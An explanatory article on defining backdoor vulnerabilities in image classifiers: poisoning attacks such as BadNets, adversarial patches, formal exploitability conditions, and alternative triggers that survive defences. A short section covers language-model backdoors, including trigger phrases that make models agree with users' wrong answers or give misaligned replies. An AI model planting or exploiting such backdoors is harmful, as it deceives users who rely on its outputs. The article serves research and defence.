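# How to define a backdoor vulnerability in a classifier: functionality, exploitability and human perception stability

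## Classifiers, triggers and where the definition comes from

A backdoor vulnerability is a weakness in a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. The classifier works well on ordinary inputs, but a particular change to the input, called the trigger, makes it give a wrong answer chosen by an attacker, even though a person would still put the input in its original class. The usual example is a traffic-sign classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the sign has a small sticker on it.

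*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor vulnerability only by how the finished model behaves. It uses a few standard ideas from machine learning to do this. For some years before that, researchers had assumed that somebody had to plant a backdoor.

### Classifiers and losses

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel if the image is in colour). A classifier usually turns these numbers into a label by computing a probability for every class and returning the class with the highest one (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025, *Machine Learning*). A neural network, the kind of classifier discussed here, computes the probabilities through a long chain of simple operations. Training sets the weights, the numbers that control these operations.

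Images and their correct labels come from a data distribution, p(x, y), which gives the probability of image x occurring with label y. For a traffic-sign classifier in a car, this distribution covers every sign the car might pass, weighted by how often it passes such signs. Nobody knows the distribution, but developers have a sample from it. They keep part of the sample out of training to test the model on new images.

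A loss function measures how wrong a single answer is. The zero-one loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for an incorrect one, so its average over the test images is the error rate. This loss jumps between two values, so it has no slope for training to follow. Training therefore normally uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss tends to infinity as the probability tends to zero (*Bound to Disagree*, 2026).

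One can also compute a loss against an incorrect label, and an attacker wants this loss to be small. For example, the loss towards "speed limit" is small whenever the model assigns high probability to that label, whatever the picture shows.

Two percentages, clean accuracy and attack success rate, summarise an attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines clean accuracy as the probability that the model correctly labels an unmodified test input, and attack success rate as the probability that it assigns an input containing the trigger to the attacker's target class.

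### The classic attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, started from a commercial arrangement. Training a large network is expensive, so a customer pays someone else to do it, and accepts the finished model if it does well on test images that the customer has kept back. A dishonest trainer can exploit this in four steps:

- copy some of the training images and stamp a small pattern on each copy;
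- change the labels of the copies to the target class;
- train the network on the originals and the copies together;
- after delivery, put the same pattern on any input that the network should get wrong.

The customer's test does not expose the fraud, because none of the test images has the pattern on it.

Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with an ordinary network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the original images. They ran all 90 attacks that turn one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some runs it fell. On digits with the bright pixel, the network failed to output the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

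They then moved to photographs of US traffic signs. Stop signs were the victim class, the class whose inputs the attacker wants to change, and speed-limit signs were the target class. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, although any driver would still have stopped with the note in plain view.

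Researchers call this kind of tampering data poisoning. Gu and colleagues found that their digit attack still worked when stamped copies made up only 10% of the training data. *BadNets* is a "dirty-label" attack because the trainer falsifies the labels. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) notes that tampering is harder to detect in a "clean-label" attack, where the poisoned images keep their original labels. Abbasi and colleagues also describe attackers who edit a trained model's weights instead of its training data. They describe triggers far less obvious than a yellow square too, such as faint overlays, slight warping of the whole picture, and patterns computed separately for each image.

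### Stamping a patch and measuring the change

A short formula describes the stamping. Tao and colleagues use it in their 2022 preprint, and Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, had used essentially the same one in 2019 to reconstruct triggers from suspect models:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·d

Here x is the original image, d is the pattern and m is the mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1. The multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. Take a grey image of nine pixels, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a patch that covers two of them:

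```
      x                 m               d                  x'
 50   60   70       0   0   0       0    0    0       50   60   70
 80   90  100       0   0   0       0    0    0       80   90  100
110  120  130       0   1   1       0  150  170      110  150  170
```

The patch raises one pixel by 30 and another by 40. Mask values between 0 and 1 blend the pattern with the image. With a mask of 0.1 everywhere and a pattern 100 levels brighter than this image at every pixel, the top left pixel becomes 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 150 = 60. Every other pixel also rises by 10, which creates a faint overlay on the whole image.

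Which of the two changes is smaller depends on the norm, the rule for turning a grid of differences into one number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three norms that researchers commonly use to study attacks. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L-infinity norm is the largest difference at any single pixel.

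| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on two pixels | 2 | 50 | 40 |
| Faint overlay on all nine | 9 | 30 | 10 |

The patch is the smaller change under the L0 norm, but the overlay is smaller under the other two norms. A limit on "the size of the trigger" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the norm.

### Attacks that need no tampering

Attackers can also fool networks that nobody has poisoned. An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small, carefully computed change that leads the model to a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change could do this. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how to compute such a change quickly, by nudging every pixel by the same tiny amount in whichever direction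 raises the model's loss. The effects of these nudges add up across thousands of pixels. Defenders train models on such examples, with partial success. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected figures for 30 models hardened in this way on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their average accuracy was 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255.

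Each of these changes is made for one image, whereas a universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that works on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built theirs by going through 10,000 training images. For each image that the current perturbation failed to fool, they added the smallest extra change that would alter the predicted class, then trimmed the total to keep it within a fixed size limit. On 50,000 other ImageNet images, a perturbation that shifted no pixel value by more than 10 levels changed the predictions of VGG-16, a widely used network, 78.3% of the time. Another, with a limit on its L2 norm, reached 90.3%. The method does not let the attacker choose which wrong class the network predicts.

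Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, chose the class they wanted the network to output and did not try to hide the change to the image. They optimised a sticker to make ImageNet networks answer "toaster" whatever else was in the picture. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, and after they put the sticker on the table it answered "toaster" with 99%. The success of such attacks depends a good deal on the target class. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which describes a more recent attack of this type, reports success rates on one network of 95.3% for "bicycle" and 14.6% for "road".

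### From planted faults to a definition

Brown's sticker behaves much like Gu's Post-it note, but under the definitions of the time only the note exploited a backdoor. Wang and colleagues defined a backdoor as a hidden pattern "trained into" a network, and wrote that it "must be injected into the model". Under this definition, whether a fault in a model is a backdoor depends on who trained the model and with what intentions.

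Tao and colleagues took a different view, borrowed from software security. A programmer may plant a flaw on purpose, but many flaws are mistakes, and an attacker can exploit either kind. Security engineers call both vulnerabilities. Tao and colleagues suspected that classifiers also have accidental flaws, and that triggers can work on normally trained models because of accidents in the data and the training.

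Their first example is a pair of patches. The injected patch comes from a poisoned ImageNet model and covers 4.6% of the picture, about 48 by 48 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. They found the other by searching an untampered VGG16 downloaded from the official website of the machine-learning toolkit PyTorch. That patch covers 0.9% of the picture, about 22 by 22 pixels. When they pasted it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the model assigned 93.82% of them to one class.

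They conclude that the second patch is easier to exploit than the first. The comparison is less rigorous than it sounds, because the poisoner picked the size of the first patch, while a search that favoured small patches produced the second. Still, the example shows that an attacker with a copy of the VGG16 model and some sample images can do what a poisoner does without touching the training data.

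Because the new definition did not require tampering, it needed another way to identify a backdoor. It had to cover Gu's yellow square and the VGG16 patch, as well as overlays, warps and colour filters, and it had to provide a test that someone could apply to a model of unknown history. Tao and colleagues later used it to search dozens of untampered models. Not everyone uses the term this broadly. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on detecting planted backdoors, counts an alarm on a clean model as a false positive.

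The definition first appeared in the preprint of November 2022. A conference version followed in 2024, in which Tao, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, kept the definition and renamed "natural" backdoors "inherent" ones. Both versions list four properties in prose, but the formal text merges two of them, that the trigger works and that the same trigger works on most inputs. That leaves three conditions:

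- Functionality: the model labels ordinary inputs with high accuracy.
- Exploitability: one and the same trigger leads the model to put most inputs of the victim class into the target class.
- Human perception stability: a person gives an input the same label with the trigger as without it, whether or not they notice the trigger.

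## Functionality and exploitability: right on clean inputs, wrong on triggered ones

Functionality and exploitability both set a limit on an average loss. Tao and colleagues call them Definitions 3.1 and 3.2.

### The two formulas

A model f has good functionality if

E[L(f(x), y)] ≤ η, for (x, y) from the data distribution

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is an input and y is its correct label;
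- f(x) is the model's output for x;
- L is a classification loss, such as cross-entropy;
- E is the expected value, the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs;
- η (eta) is a small non-negative threshold.

The original formula has absolute-value bars around the average. They change nothing, because neither cross-entropy nor the zero-one loss is ever negative.

A model f is exploitable by a trigger g if

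E[L(f(g(x)), y_t)] ≤ τ, for x from the victim class y_v

Here g is a function that changes an input, y_t is the target class, and τ (tau) is another small threshold. The average covers only inputs whose correct label is y_v, and it measures the loss against the wrong label, y_t.

To check the traffic-sign classifier's functionality, one averages the loss over all kinds of signs, each against its correct label. To check exploitability, one adds the yellow square to stop signs only and averages the loss against the label "speed limit".

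The attacker fixes g before averaging, so the same function has to work on most stop signs. Tao and colleagues call this trigger uniformity. The formula puts no limit on what g may do to an image.

Tao and colleagues describe f as a function from inputs to labels. That works for the zero-one loss, but cross-entropy needs probabilities, so with that loss f(x) has to mean the model's list of class probabilities.

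### One victim class or all of them

The exploitability formula describes a label-specific backdoor, which works on a single victim class. In the 2024 paper, the formula for a universal backdoor has y in place of y_v, so the average covers inputs of every class.

A universal backdoor does not have to work on every class. With ten equally common classes, it can succeed 90% of the time overall and still fail completely on one of them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, produced an uneven backdoor of this kind in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the bottom right corner of some images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled these images 7, and mixed them with correctly labelled digits. After training, the classifier labelled almost every test image of 0 to 4 as a 7 when the patch was added, but only 60.5% of the images of 5, 6, 8 and 9,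 which had never had the patch in training. If all ten digits are equally common and the 7s with a patch are still labelled 7, the universal success rate is about 84%, well above the rate for 5, 6, 8 and 9.

Researchers also differ on whether the success rate should count test items that already belong to the target class. Tao and colleagues calculate the universal success rate over the whole test set, while *BITE* (2022), a paper on attacks against text classifiers, excludes those items. If a trigger has no effect on a perfect classifier with ten equally common classes, its success rate is 10% by the first method and 0% by the second. The gap is only 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 classes, but 50 points with two, such as positive and negative film reviews.

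### From average loss to success rate

Papers on backdoors usually report success rates, whereas Definition 3.2 limits an average loss. A short argument connects the two when L is cross-entropy.

Suppose the trigger fails on some input, meaning that a class other than the target gets the highest probability. This class has at least as much probability as the target, and their probabilities sum to at most 1. The target's probability is therefore at most 1/2, and the loss on this input is at least −ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.693.

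Now let q be the share of victim inputs on which the trigger fails. These inputs add at least q × ln 2 to the average, and the others cannot add less than zero. If the average is at most τ, then q × ln 2 ≤ τ, which gives

q ≤ τ / ln 2

| Threshold τ | Highest possible failure rate | Lowest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| 0.05 | 7.2% | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 14.4% | 85.6% |
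| 0.3 | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0% |

No better general guarantee exists, because a model could assign the target a probability just under 1/2 whenever the trigger fails and almost 1 whenever it works, which would bring its failure rate arbitrarily close to the limit. The same argument applies to functionality, so an η of 0.1 guarantees a clean accuracy of at least about 85.6%.

A high success rate, however, does not guarantee a low average loss. Suppose a trigger works on 94 of 100 inputs, and the model gives the target class a probability of one in a million on the other six. Each of those six has a loss of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, so the average loss is at least 0.06 × 13.8 ≈ 0.83, even if the loss on the other 94 is zero. The trigger therefore fails Definition 3.2 for any threshold up to 0.8.

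The patch that Tao and colleagues found on the untampered VGG16 network had a success rate of 93.82%. That rate alone does not show whether the patch satisfies the formula with cross-entropy, because the answer also depends on how confident the network was about the remaining 6% of images.

A trigger that always works can also exceed the loss threshold if the model's confidence is low. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.51 on every triggered input, the attack always succeeds, but the average loss is 0.67. Two models that give the same label to every possible input can therefore differ in whether they have a backdoor.

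The zero-one loss removes this problem. Its average is the failure rate, so Definition 3.2 becomes "the success rate is at least 1 − τ". Tao and colleagues require only "a classification loss such as cross-entropy", which allows this choice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), states its conditions directly as probabilities. A triggered input whose correct label is not the target must get the target label with probability at least 1 − ε_atk, for a small constant ε_atk. They also hold that if two classifiers label every input identically and one is clean, the other is clean too.

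In practice Tao and colleagues search for triggers by minimising a loss, then judge what they have found by its success rate.

### Why the definition needs each condition

Without the functionality condition, a broken model would count as having a backdoor. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "speed limit" with near certainty is exploitable by a trigger that changes nothing, because its loss towards "speed limit" is already close to zero on stop signs. It also meets the perception condition, since a person gives the unchanged picture the same label. Only the functionality condition excludes this model, because its accuracy on ordinary signs is poor.

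Without exploitability, on the other hand, every accurate model would qualify, again with a trigger that changes nothing.

Functionality and exploitability together are not enough either. The function g could discard the input and always return the same photograph of a speed-limit sign. If the model assigns "speed limit" a probability of 0.95 on this photograph, the loss is 0.05 for every stop sign the attacker starts from. Any accurate model is exploitable in this way, but this is not a flaw in the model, because a person would also call the new picture a speed-limit sign. The definition needs human perception stability to exclude such replacements.

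Even with all three conditions, an ordinary classification error can meet the formal definition of a backdoor vulnerability if accuracy is averaged over the whole data distribution. Imagine a classifier for 1,000 equally common classes whose only mistake is labeling every whippet as a greyhound. Its accuracy is 99.9%, and with whippets as the victim class and greyhounds as the target class, it is exploitable by a trigger that leaves the input unchanged.

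One could close this gap by also requiring high accuracy on the victim class. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) defines a conventional backdoor more strictly, requiring that each input get its correct label without the trigger and the target label with it. The whippets fail this test because the model never labels them correctly. However, a single failure would disqualify a backdoor under this definition, so a practical version would have to tolerate some failures, as Tao and colleagues' averages do.

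### Choosing the thresholds

Tao and colleagues give no values for η or τ. They say only that both are small.

Their discussion of results gives a rough idea of the success rate they require. They tested 20 normally trained models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Triggers that slightly warp the picture had an average success rate of 31.50%, and they concluded that these models have no natural backdoor of this type. Elsewhere they describe a rate of 50% as "much higher than random guessing", which would give 10%. But 31.50% is also well above 10%, and the rate on one model reached 46.38%. Their results do not determine where the threshold should be, and moving it would change the number of backdoors they found.

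An absolute limit on η works poorly for difficult tasks. A normally trained ResNet50, a widely used network, labels 75.80% of ImageNet test images correctly, so its average zero-one loss is 0.242. With η = 0.1, it could not have a backdoor vulnerability, however reliably a trigger fooled it. With η = 0.25 it could, but a version that Tao and colleagues tested after strong training against adversarial examples could not, because its accuracy is only 56.13%. A developer could then make a vulnerable model no longer meet the definition by lowering its accuracy.

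The alternative is to compare the model with an outside standard. In Gu and colleagues' outsourcing arrangement, the customer's target accuracy, a*, can come from practical needs, a contract, or a simpler model the customer has trained in-house. Choudhary and colleagues start from a well-trained classifier with an error rate below ε. They allow the tampered version an error rate of up to ε + c, where c is an increase too small for users to notice.

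Whether people notice a drop in accuracy depends on what they can compare the model with. Choudhary and colleagues' attack lowers accuracy by 1.5 to 8 percentage points. Someone would probably notice an eight-point loss if they had the original model, but might not if they had only the tampered one. A normally trained model has no earlier version to compare it with, so the nearest substitute is the accuracy of other models for the same task.

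Some researchers also judge a trigger by comparing its success rate on a poisoned model with its success rate on a clean one. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, studied attacks on text classifiers in which the attacker triggers the backdoor by rewriting a sentence in a particular style, such as that of poetry or the Bible. They found that the same rewriting succeeded 79% to 91% of the time on models trained on clean data. They propose subtracting this rate from the rate on the poisoned model.

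On a set of film reviews, the poetry trigger succeeded 93.35% of the time on a poisoned model and 79.45% on a clean one, a difference of only 13.90 points. A conventional trigger, which inserts fixed words, succeeded 100% of the time on the poisoned model and 8.92% on the clean one, a difference of 91.08 points. Shen and colleagues concluded that most of the success of style attacks comes from something other than the planted backdoor.

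This subtraction measures what the poisoning added, whereas Definition 3.2 concerns only what the trigger does to the model being tested. Under that definition, a rate of 79.45% on a clean model may be evidence that the clean model is vulnerable too. The evidence is not conclusive, because Shen and colleagues found that the rewriting had changed the meaning of some reviews so much that the target label had become correct. Those cases fail the perception condition and should not count as successes.

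### Triggers that work only in the rain

Definition 3.2 sorts inputs by class, but Ma and colleagues designed an attack whose trigger works only on images with an "innocuous feature". This feature occurs in many classes and has nothing to do with the model's task. It can be a smile in face recognition or rain in traffic-sign recognition.

To plant such a backdoor, the attacker poisons the training data with two kinds of images. Some show signs in the rain with a white square, labelled as the target class. The others show signs in dry weather with the same square and their correct labels, which teach the model to ignore the square in dry weather.

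In Ma and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment, the backdoored model gave the target label to 98.9% of rainy signs with the square and 1.1% of dry signs with the square. Its accuracy on clean signs was 97.5%, compared with 98.2% for a model without the backdoor. They calculate the attack success rate only over images that have the feature, in this case rain, so their attack success rate is 98.9%.

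Under Definition 3.2, by contrast, the square fails as a trigger for any small τ. Suppose one stop sign in five is in the rain. The success rate over the whole victim class is then 0.2 × 98.9% + 0.8 × 1.1%, or about 21%, and the average cross-entropy is at least 0.55. The square is still dangerous, because an attacker can wait for rain.

One way to bring this attack under the definition is to narrow the victim class to rainy stop signs. This works only if the narrower class is defined without using the model's outputs. Otherwise one could take any trigger, select the few images on which it works, and call them the victim class.

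The other option is to make the feature part of the trigger, so that g adds both rain and a white square to any stop sign. This is realistic for some features. Ma and colleagues simulated the rain with image-editing software, and they note that attackers could create other features digitally as well. The trigger then works on the whole class, but it changes the picture more, and the perception condition has to account for that.

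### Attacks with several target classes

The formula also has a single target class, y_t. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which one trigger's target depends on the input's correct class, y. A function G gives the target for each y. For ten classes numbered 0 to 9, a common choice is G(y) = (y + 1) mod 10, which maps each class to the next and class 9 to class 0.

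The attack used a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and poisoned 5% of the training data. The success rate was 97.4% with one target class and 86.7% with ten.

A test for a universal backdoor would not detect the ten-target attack, because each target class receives only about a tenth of the triggered images, no more than random guessing would give. A label-specific test can detect it, since the same square is a working trigger for each of the ten pairs of victim and target class, but only if the tester tries one of those pairs. Ten classes give 90 possible pairs, and Tao and colleagues tried three to five random pairs per model. Five random pairs would miss all ten planted ones about 55% of the time.

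Assuming a single target can leave defenders exposed to attacks with several. Wang and colleagues tested *Neural Cleanse*, the 2019 method for reconstructing triggers, on both kinds of attack. It reduced the single-target attack's success rate from 97.4% to 6.0%, but the ten-target attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time.

Definition 3.2 extends easily to such attacks by replacing y_t with G(y), averaging over all the classes under attack, and requiring G(y) to differ from y. Gu and colleagues already allowed for these attacks in 2017, with a function that assigns a label to each triggered input.

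They also included untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer is a success, but Definition 3.2 does not cover these. If a sticker makes a classifier mistake stop signs for twenty other signs, the average loss towards each of those labels is high, even though a car relying on the classifier may still drive through the junction.

### Models that generate text

A model that writes text has no fixed set of classes, and most prompts have many acceptable answers, but for some prompts one can still check whether the answer is correct. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the models agreed with the user instead. The attack success rate was close to 100%, and accuracy without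 the phrase was about 88%.

In other cases researchers count how often a chosen behaviour occurs. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the rate of the behaviour with and without the trigger, and the score on a benchmark of ordinary tasks. The rate without the trigger is needed because a model could do well on a benchmark and still, for example, add an advertisement to every reply.

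Clarke and colleagues also compare rates with and without the trigger, which here is the name Michael. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on lists of numbers. A copy of the model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 of the lists, all for prompts containing the name. The ordinary model wrote another 100,000 for prompts without it. The trained model then gave German answers to 72.0% of conversational prompts that mentioned Michael and 0% of those that didn't. These answers were not incorrect just because they were in German, but the German was unrequested.

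In another of their experiments, the trigger was an instruction to care only about passing an automatic grading script. The model's responses were harmful or otherwise misaligned 15.7% of the time with this instruction and 4.5% of the time with an ordinary one. A 15.7% success rate would be too low for an attack on a traffic-sign classifier but could be more than high enough for an attack on a model that millions of people talk to, so a sensible value of τ depends on how much harm the behaviour does.

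## What counts as one trigger

Tao and colleagues separate backdoors from adversarial examples by trigger uniformity, the requirement that the same function g work on most inputs of the victim class. An attacker with a working sticker can put it on any stop sign, whereas an adversarial example normally has to be computed separately for each image.

Universal adversarial perturbations need a separate argument to distinguish them from backdoor triggers, because a single perturbation also works on most images. Tao and colleagues say that, unlike backdoors, these perturbations have no target class, alter only the input, stay within an L-infinity limit and must be imperceptible. The L-infinity limit and the lack of a target class do not hold in general. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also built perturbations with an L2 limit, and Tao and colleagues' own 2024 paper cites a study of "double targeted"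 universal perturbations.

A universal perturbation that reliably produces one target label meets the exploitability condition. It counts as a backdoor trigger if people still give the perturbed images their original labels. The definition also covers patches and filters, which matters in practice. Tao and colleagues tested a defence designed to guarantee correct labels under universal perturbations. It gave this guarantee for 66% of handwritten digits and 41% of CIFAR-10 images, but for none of the images with added patch triggers.

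### Any procedure is a function

The exploitability formula does not achieve the separation from adversarial examples, as a four-step argument shows:

1. The formula asks only for a function g that takes an input and returns an input.
2. A program that takes an image, computes an adversarial change towards the target class for that image, and returns the result is such a function. If the program uses random numbers, fixing them in advance makes its output depend on the image alone.
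3. If most images in the victim class have adversarial examples that the model confidently puts in the target class, this program makes the average loss towards that class small.
4. The changes are so slight that a person gives the images the same labels as before.

Any accurate model with such adversarial examples therefore has a backdoor vulnerability under the formal definition. The program changes each image differently, but it is the same function for every image, so the uniformity requirement does not exclude it.

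A definition could require a trigger to put the same pattern in the same place in every image. This is better than requiring the same change to every image, which, read literally, would exclude even a simple patch. Setting a pixel to 150 adds 100 if its original value was 50, but only 30 if it was 120.

Tao and colleagues cannot give this reply, because they count "dynamic" backdoors, whose trigger pattern and position vary from image to image. They found one in DenseNet-161, an untampered ImageNet network. Its triggers covered 6% of each image and made the network label every cat in the test as a bird. They accept these as a single trigger because a fixed function computes the pattern and position from the image, but the program in step 2 is also a fixed function.

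Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, had already built something between a sticker and a fresh attack on each image. They trained a second network to redraw pictures so that a particular classifier would misread them. The training minimises a sum of two terms:

β × (difference between the new image and the original) + (difference between the classifier's output and the desired output)

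The desired output puts the target class first and keeps the other classes in their original order. For example, if the target is 7, a redrawn 3 should get 7 as its most probable label and 3 as the second most probable. A smaller β allows larger changes to the image.

Baluja and Fischer trained ten of these networks, one for each target digit, against a classifier with 98.6% accuracy. The average success rate ranged from 61.8% to 95.9%, depending on the network's design and on β. The smallest β gave the highest success rates but also the redrawn digits least faithful to the originals, so step 4 of the argument is weakest for the networks that best support step 3.

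Their ImageNet experiments show that the transition from a fixed pattern to image-specific changes can be gradual. One network design added roughly the same ghostly football to every picture, while others altered each picture differently. For instance, one network darkened the lines on the tarmac beneath a space shuttle to get it labeled "zebra".

Tao and colleagues search for triggers with a similar objective, which combines a loss towards the target class with a weighted penalty on the size of the change. For dynamic triggers, they use networks to generate the position and the pattern. This kind of trigger is in effect an adversarial transformation network that can alter only a limited number of pixels.

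### Four ways to restrict the trigger

The definition could exclude some of these functions by adding a condition on g. The table shows whether each of four possible conditions would exclude a fixed patch, a transformation network, a program that runs a new attack on the model for each image, or a stored list of changes for particular images.

| Condition on g | Fixed patch | Transformation network | Fresh attack | Stored list |
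|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern in the same place | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Short description | Allowed | Depends on the limit | Excluded if the model's weights count | Excluded |
| No access to the model during use | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Success on new inputs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |

One way to limit g to a family of functions is to require the same pattern in the same place. This gives a clear boundary but leaves out dynamic triggers, warps and filters. A wider family could include them, but every result would then depend on the family chosen. A model could be vulnerable to patches but not to filters, and a search would miss any kind of trigger that nobody had thought to include.

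A limit on the length of the trigger's description sounds more general. The patch from the untampered VGG16 network takes about 22 × 22 × 3 = 1,452 numbers, plus its position, while a list of separate changes for 1,000 colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150 million. But the program that computes a new attack for each image is only a few lines long, so the limit excludes it only if the count includes the weights of the model it uses. Counting weights also lengthens the description of dynamic triggers, because the networks that generate them have many weights, and there is no obvious place to set the limit.

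If g has no access to the model, it matches the situation of someone who has to prepare a sticker at home. This restriction also rules out the program in step 2. But a transformation network needs the classifier only during its own training, and can then alter new images without it. "Access" is also hard to define, since some of Baluja and Fischer's networks started from a copy of the first few layers of the classifier they were trained to attack.

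The formula already requires success on new inputs, because it averages over the whole data distribution rather than a fixed set of images. This excludes the stored list but not a method that works on any image.

A trigger should not have to work on other models to count, because one that works on only one model is still a danger to that model's users. Requiring it to work on others would usually rule out a transformation network. One such network succeeded 82.5% of the time on its own classifier, but 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four others, including one of identical design.

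The most workable fix combines several of these conditions. The tester chooses a family of functions before examining the model, fits the trigger on some images, and measures its success on others without adjusting it further. If the family is wide enough, a transformation network still counts as a trigger. That seems acceptable, because an attacker could build one into a camera app and use it much like a filter. However, many ordinary models would then have backdoors, so calling a model backdoored would be less informative.

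### What the experiments already assume

The experiments by Tao and colleagues come close to this repaired definition, although the formal text does not mention it. They search for g in two forms:

g(x) = (1 − m(x))·x + m(x)·d(x)

g(x) = Decoder(conv(Encoder(x)))

The first extends the formula for stamping a patch by letting the mask m and the pattern d depend on the image. According to the 2022 preprint, this is meant to cover dynamic attacks. In the second, an existing encoder network turns the image into more abstract features. A convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, changes these features, and a decoder turns them back into an image. The search adjusts only the convolution's weights.

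The first form alone does not restrict g, because g can be any program if the mask is 1 everywhere and d(x) is that program's output. The restrictions come from the details of each search. Ordinary patches use a constant mask and pattern, dynamic triggers use masks and patterns generated by networks of limited size, and in both cases the change must stay within a size limit.

The amount of data used to build a trigger is another restriction. Tao and colleagues built most triggers from 300 images for ImageNet models and 100 for CIFAR-10 models, then measured the success rate on the whole test set or on all its images of the victim class. A patch built from 100 images that works on thousands of new ones cannot contain a separate perturbation for each image. Dynamic and input-aware triggers, which also vary with the image, needed 2,000 images for ImageNet and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The objection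 therefore does not undermine the results for patches and filters, but the dynamic and input-aware triggers are much closer to adversarial examples.

### Different triggers for one backdoor

A planted backdoor can also respond to patterns that its maker never used. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found such alternative triggers without knowing the original one. They put a noise-removing network in front of a poisoned classifier and took its most common answer over many noisy copies of each image. Small changes to the image then had less effect, so adversarial changes had to be large and often contained conspicuous patches of colour. A person then picked out a suspicious region and made a new trigger patch from the region or its colour.

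In a five-class ImageNet classifier, the best of these patches succeeded on 89.2% of test images, compared with 72.6% for the original trigger. Each patch was the same for all images, so it meets even a strict uniformity requirement.

In a user study by Sun and colleagues, five people with basic knowledge of machine learning used the method to make patches that succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. This is good evidence that the patches exploited something the poisoning had created, but it does not show that clean models have no triggers. Tao and colleagues had a success rate of only about 2% with this method on a clean ImageNet model, yet they found the highly effective patch on clean VGG16 with their own search.

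*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* takes the idea further but gives up the single patch. It defines a trigger as a function g with two properties, for small constants ε₁ and ε₂:

distance(g(x), x) ≤ ε₁

P(f(g(x)) = y_t) ≥ 1 − ε₂

An alternative trigger is any other function that sends most inputs to the target class. The researchers optimise their alternative trigger, g, separately for each image in up to 200 small steps, so g is very nearly the program in step 2.

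They planted four types of backdoor and then tested three defences. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons, NAD retrains it to imitate the internal activity of a clean model, and unlearning retrains it on images that carry the original trigger but are correctly labelled. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 for the original and alternative triggers after BAN and NAD.

| Planted trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
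|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Faint overlay | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Pattern computed for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Unlearning reduced the success rate of most of the original triggers to near chance, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective. The researchers also tried unlearning their own alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10, new alternative triggers then succeeded 95% to 99% of the time against three of the four backdoors, even when no pixel value could change by more than 8 levels out of 255.

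According to the paper's introduction, alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time after defences. Some of the unlearning results reach that figure. The eight results for BAN and NAD all fall short of it, but they are far above the 10% expected from guessing. The experiments don't show whether the alternative triggers use the planted backdoor or an adversarial weakness that any ordinary model would have.

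### A direction in feature space

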